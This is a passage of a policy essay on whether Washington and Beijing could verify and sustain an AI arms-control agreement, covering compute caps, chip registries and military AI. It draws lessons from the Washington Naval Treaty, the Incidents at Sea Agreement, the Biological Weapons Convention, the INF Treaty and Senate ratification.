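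Records could help a little. Each weapon might keep a sealed log of who approved an attack and when, which an investigator could open after a disputed incident. But the log could expose tactics, and a shot-down drone may leave no log. Even an accurate log could show only that an officer pressed a button. If that officer approved a hundred computer-recommended targets in ten minutes, the two sides might never agree on whether a human had made the decisions.

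The existing promise on nuclear weapons has the same weakness. Officers could still explain their procedures to one another or hold joint exercises on how to handle a false alarm. This would give some reassurance without proving compliance.

### What Washington and Beijing could verify, and when

| Agreement | Could they check it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release, open-weight models | Now | Agreeing on the tests |
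| Chip counts at declared data centres | Now, with inspectors | Access |
| Testing before release, closed models | After a few years of work | A secure place that both sides trust |
| Cap of 10^27 operations | After a few years of work | Monitoring known data centres |
| Cap of 10^24 operations | Perhaps never with confidence | A few hundred missing chips are enough |
| Human control of military decisions | Probably never in detail | Secrecy and software that changes |

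According to the RAND, Oxford and MIRI surveys, verification of large-scale AI work should become possible if governments invest in it. Their agreement is weaker evidence because the same small group of specialists wrote much of this research. Miles Brundage co-wrote the RAND and Oxford surveys, and Aaron Scher co-wrote the Oxford and MIRI ones. In one of the surveys, Baker and colleagues warn that governments will probably be able to evade the technical methods until researchers improve them substantially.

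The estimate for a cap of 10^27 operations will also go out of date. If training efficiency triples each year, then in about four years a run of 10^25 operations would produce what takes 10^27 today, and 1,000 hidden H100s could finish that run in ten months. A high cap would be useful for a few years at most, unless governments also slowed the research that makes training more efficient.

Counting chips is the most urgent task, because a registry can do little about chips that disappeared before it was set up, and Nvidia alone is expected to make nearly six million more this year. Engineers can improve meters and network monitors later and install them in existing data centres.

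## Would an agreement hold? The record of earlier arms control

Power meters and chip registries can help only if both governments let inspectors use them, and rivals have usually refused inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this is because inspectors might learn more than whether a country is complying. For example, an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also sees how well it is defended.

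### Why rivals refuse inspectors

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one country could secretly arm while another watches it. In each period, cheating costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, the other country detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the model's discount for future payoffs, a deal deters cheating when

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

S is the largest reward the other country can offer for compliance, and G is what the cheater gains from having the new weapon. The cheater loses the reward if it is caught or if it succeeds, because its rival then learns of the weapon.

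Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If cheating has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, a 33 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the chance of detection has to be 88 percent. Cheating on an AI agreement could therefore be hard to deter, since a cheater might make rapid progress.

In the model, a deal is possible even when the temptation to cheat is strong, because a country can always admit more inspectors. A deal becomes impossible when admitting enough inspectors would give the other side too large a military advantage.

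Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, who wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that protected him. Saddam had reason to worry, because the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while Washington was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Beijing's refusal to let inspectors into a data centre would likewise be weak evidence of cheating.

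### Where AI falls on two scales

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 weapons technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used.

Prospects are worst when both problems occur together, which they call the "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Governments tried many times to limit these technologies, but the only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems.

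Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. But they left microprocessors and other components out of their data, so their evidence applies more directly to AI weapons than to chips. A rough placement would be:

| | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widespread is it? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters of AI chips | Hardly | Many uses, but a limited number of buildings | Nuclear plants, which inspectors visit |
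| Trained models | No | Nearly everywhere | Cyber weapons, with no agreement |
| AI in weapons and command systems | Only with access to the software | Spreading through the armed forces | Modern drones, with no agreement |

A cap on training compute partly avoids the first problem because it applies whatever the model is for. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers could similarly have banned all mechanised vehicles in the 1920s. That would have been easier to check than a limit on tanks, but civilians would have lost their cars and lorries. A compute cap would also deprive civilians of some of the benefits of advanced AI, so both governments would have to fear the technology enough to accept that loss.

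A technology's position on these scales can also change. In 1964 Washington and Moscow failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because their space rockets and missiles looked alike. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, and the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe think this difference helped make the missile limits of the 1970s possible, while Coe and Vaynman think better spy satellites mattered more.

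Harack and colleagues advise building training clusters away from military computers, which would make AI easier to inspect too. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but argues that this separation could make a limit on superintelligence workable. Scher and colleagues include a version of the separation in their proposed treaty. It would be hard to maintain if companies kept using the same clusters to train models and to serve customers, including armies.

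### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

The treaty allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each of battleships and similar large warships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No such ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, according to the text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

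Japanese naval officers protested against their lower allowance. The historian Tadashi Nakatani explains that Japan's delegate, Kato Tomosaburo, accepted it in return for a ban on new fortifications on many Pacific islands. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* adds that the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, agreed to the ban because he believed Congress wouldn't pay for bases there anyway.

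The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because battleships took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any extra ones. But the treaty set no total limit on cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, so the navies competed to build those until a second treaty in 1930. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the 1922 treaty, and the limits expired two years later.

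The R Street Institute argues that Japan gained because the other navies had spent years planning around the treaty limits. This argument has some merit, but Congress had also chosen not to build all the ships the treaties allowed.

A cap on training compute alone would push developers towards better algorithms, just as the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty's cap on battleships pushed navies into a race in cruisers. An AI agreement should not go without inspectors as that treaty did, because a developer can train a dangerous model in weeks inside an ordinary-looking building.

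### The Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972

In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with two Soviet warships in two days. Five years later the two governments agreed on rules for how their ships should behave near each other. They also agreed to warn of dangerous exercises and to hold regular reviews. The agreement didn't need inspections because each captain could see what the other ship was doing.

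The agreement didn't stop every confrontation. Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988. But naval officers kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when many other contacts stopped, and the agreement outlasted the Soviet Union.

It probably helped that people who understood ships ran the process, which suggests that people who understand AI should run the new incident channel. MacCarthy and Schonander think the 2024 AI talks in Geneva suffered because only the American side sent technical experts.

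Vaynman and Volpe also recommend regulating behaviour when governments can't verify limits on a technology. But governments can then respond only after the harm is done. With AI, they may not even know who caused it, whereas a captain could see which ship had come too close.

### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, making or keeping biological weapons but allows peaceful research, which can use the same germs and equipment. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

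The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and only in 1992 did Russian President Boris Yeltsin admit that the military was responsible. The convention remains in force but still has no routine inspections.

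In 1980, Washington publicly raised suspicions that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention at Sverdlovsk, but it couldn't prove them. R Street therefore goes too far in saying that the countries that complied never saw the cheating coming. The United States gave up little by signing the convention, because President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. A country that stopped training its best AI models could lose far more if its rival cheated.

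This is the strongest precedent against a ban on AI research, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose for new algorithms. Forbidden research can look just like permitted research, and a government can order its scientists to keep quiet. It is a weaker precedent against a high limit on training compute, because the largest training runs need tens of thousands of chips, while a scientist can grow germs in a small laboratory.

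### The INF Treaty, 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, with inspectors watching.

Coe and Vaynman describe how the negotiators made inspection acceptable. Washington first proposed visits at any time to any missile-related site, then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own secret factories. It later proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence more than military secrets.

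The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. American officials later said that Russia had begun testing a banned cruise missile by the end of that decade, but they didn't accuse it publicly until 2014. Russia denied the charge. The United States left the treaty in 2019, both because of the alleged violation and because China, which had never joined, had built many missiles of the kind it banned.

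The sensor is an encouraging precedent for AI, because the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would protect secrets in much the same way. Destroying the weapons is a less useful precedent. A crushed missile is gone, but a company could delete an AI model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere.

### Do opponents or supporters have the better history?

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because America wants stability and its rivals want to overturn the existing order. The INF Treaty is hard to reconcile with this argument, because Washington and Moscow deeply distrusted each other when they signed it in 1987, yet they eliminated a whole class of missiles.

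Dodge and Hochberg cite the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany violated openly while other countries did nothing. But Coe and Vaynman found that British and French officials thought the Allied inspections in Germany had worked while they lasted. The other countries lacked the will to respond, and an AI treaty could fail in the same way even with perfect monitoring. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) makes the related argument that Washington avoids confronting violators to protect the negotiating process. Washington's slow response to Russia's missile fits this complaint.

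Dodge and Hochberg also cite Atoms for Peace, the nuclear assistance programme that President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1953, some of whose technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. This is a good argument against getting countries to join an AI treaty by giving them chips they could keep after leaving.

Supporters of an agreement also cite precedents. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, notes that bitter adversaries have cooperated to safeguard dangerous materials. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or fewer than one a year. The total includes terms that winners imposed on defeated enemies. It shows that rivals can sign agreements, but not whether they kept them.

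Cameron argues in *What History Can Teach* (2020) that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain threats to their shared dominance. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, barred most other countries from getting the bomb while the superpowers kept theirs. This record suggests that Washington and Beijing are more likely to agree to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and third countries than to limit themselves.

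China would seek an advantage in any agreement, as opponents rightly say, and so would the United States. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows that governments have often sought disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time, as the Nixon administration did in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. An agreement can still hold if each side prefers it to an unrestricted race.

### The Senate and the next president

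A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 and New START by 71 to 26, but in 1999 it rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests. To win votes for New START, President Barack Obama promised about $85 billion for nuclear weapons facilities and programmes. Senators who now want tighter chip controls might demand a similar concession before accepting limits on American AI.

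Congress could instead authorise an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did for the first US-Soviet limits on missile launchers in 1972. The president can also make a political commitment alone, which is much faster but easy for a successor to drop, as Trump did in 2018 with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Any of these routes would probably still require a new law to enforce a training cap on private companies.

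Arms control agreements last mainly when both governments keep finding them useful, and ratification has a limited effect. The Senate never approved the SALT II treaty of 1979, but the United States and the Soviet Union broadly observed its limits until 1986. The Senate did approve the INF Treaty, but a president later withdrew from it without asking the Senate.

Vaynman argues that political upheaval can make agreements more likely. A government that is 90 percent sure its rival will cheat won't sign. If a change in the rival's politics lowers its certainty to 50 percent, a deal with strong inspections may be worth the risk. By this logic, the arrival of a new American president in January 2029 could make Beijing reconsider whether Washington would cheat, but Washington has had little comparable reason to revise its view of Xi, who faces no term limit.

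The pace of AI progress is a harder problem. Hughes and the other delegates settled the naval treaty in under three months, while the INF talks took seven years, including a break. If training efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train at the start of talks would take about a quarter fewer after three months and only about 5 × 10^22 after seven years. Negotiators would therefore have to let a technical body change the limits without Senate approval each time, which would give senators another reason to object.

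### Early signs that an agreement could last

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* suggests that it may be too early for limits and favours confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness. Several steps of this kind would also show whether a later agreement had a chance:

- **A trial inspection.** In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, two years before the Senate approved the treaties that relied on such measurements. Each government could now let the other test its monitoring equipment at one civilian data centre.
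- **Separate buildings.** If either government began moving military AI out of large commercial data centres, it would be spending real money to make inspections safer.
- **Senators in the room.** The Senate set up a bipartisan group in 1985 to observe arms talks with Moscow. A similar group for the AI dialogue would suggest that the White House wanted an agreement its successors could keep.
- **An answer to a small violation.** If one side missed a deadline for reporting an incident, the other could complain promptly and get a correction without ending the talks. If Washington stayed silent to protect the dialogue, it would be repeating its mistake with the INF Treaty.
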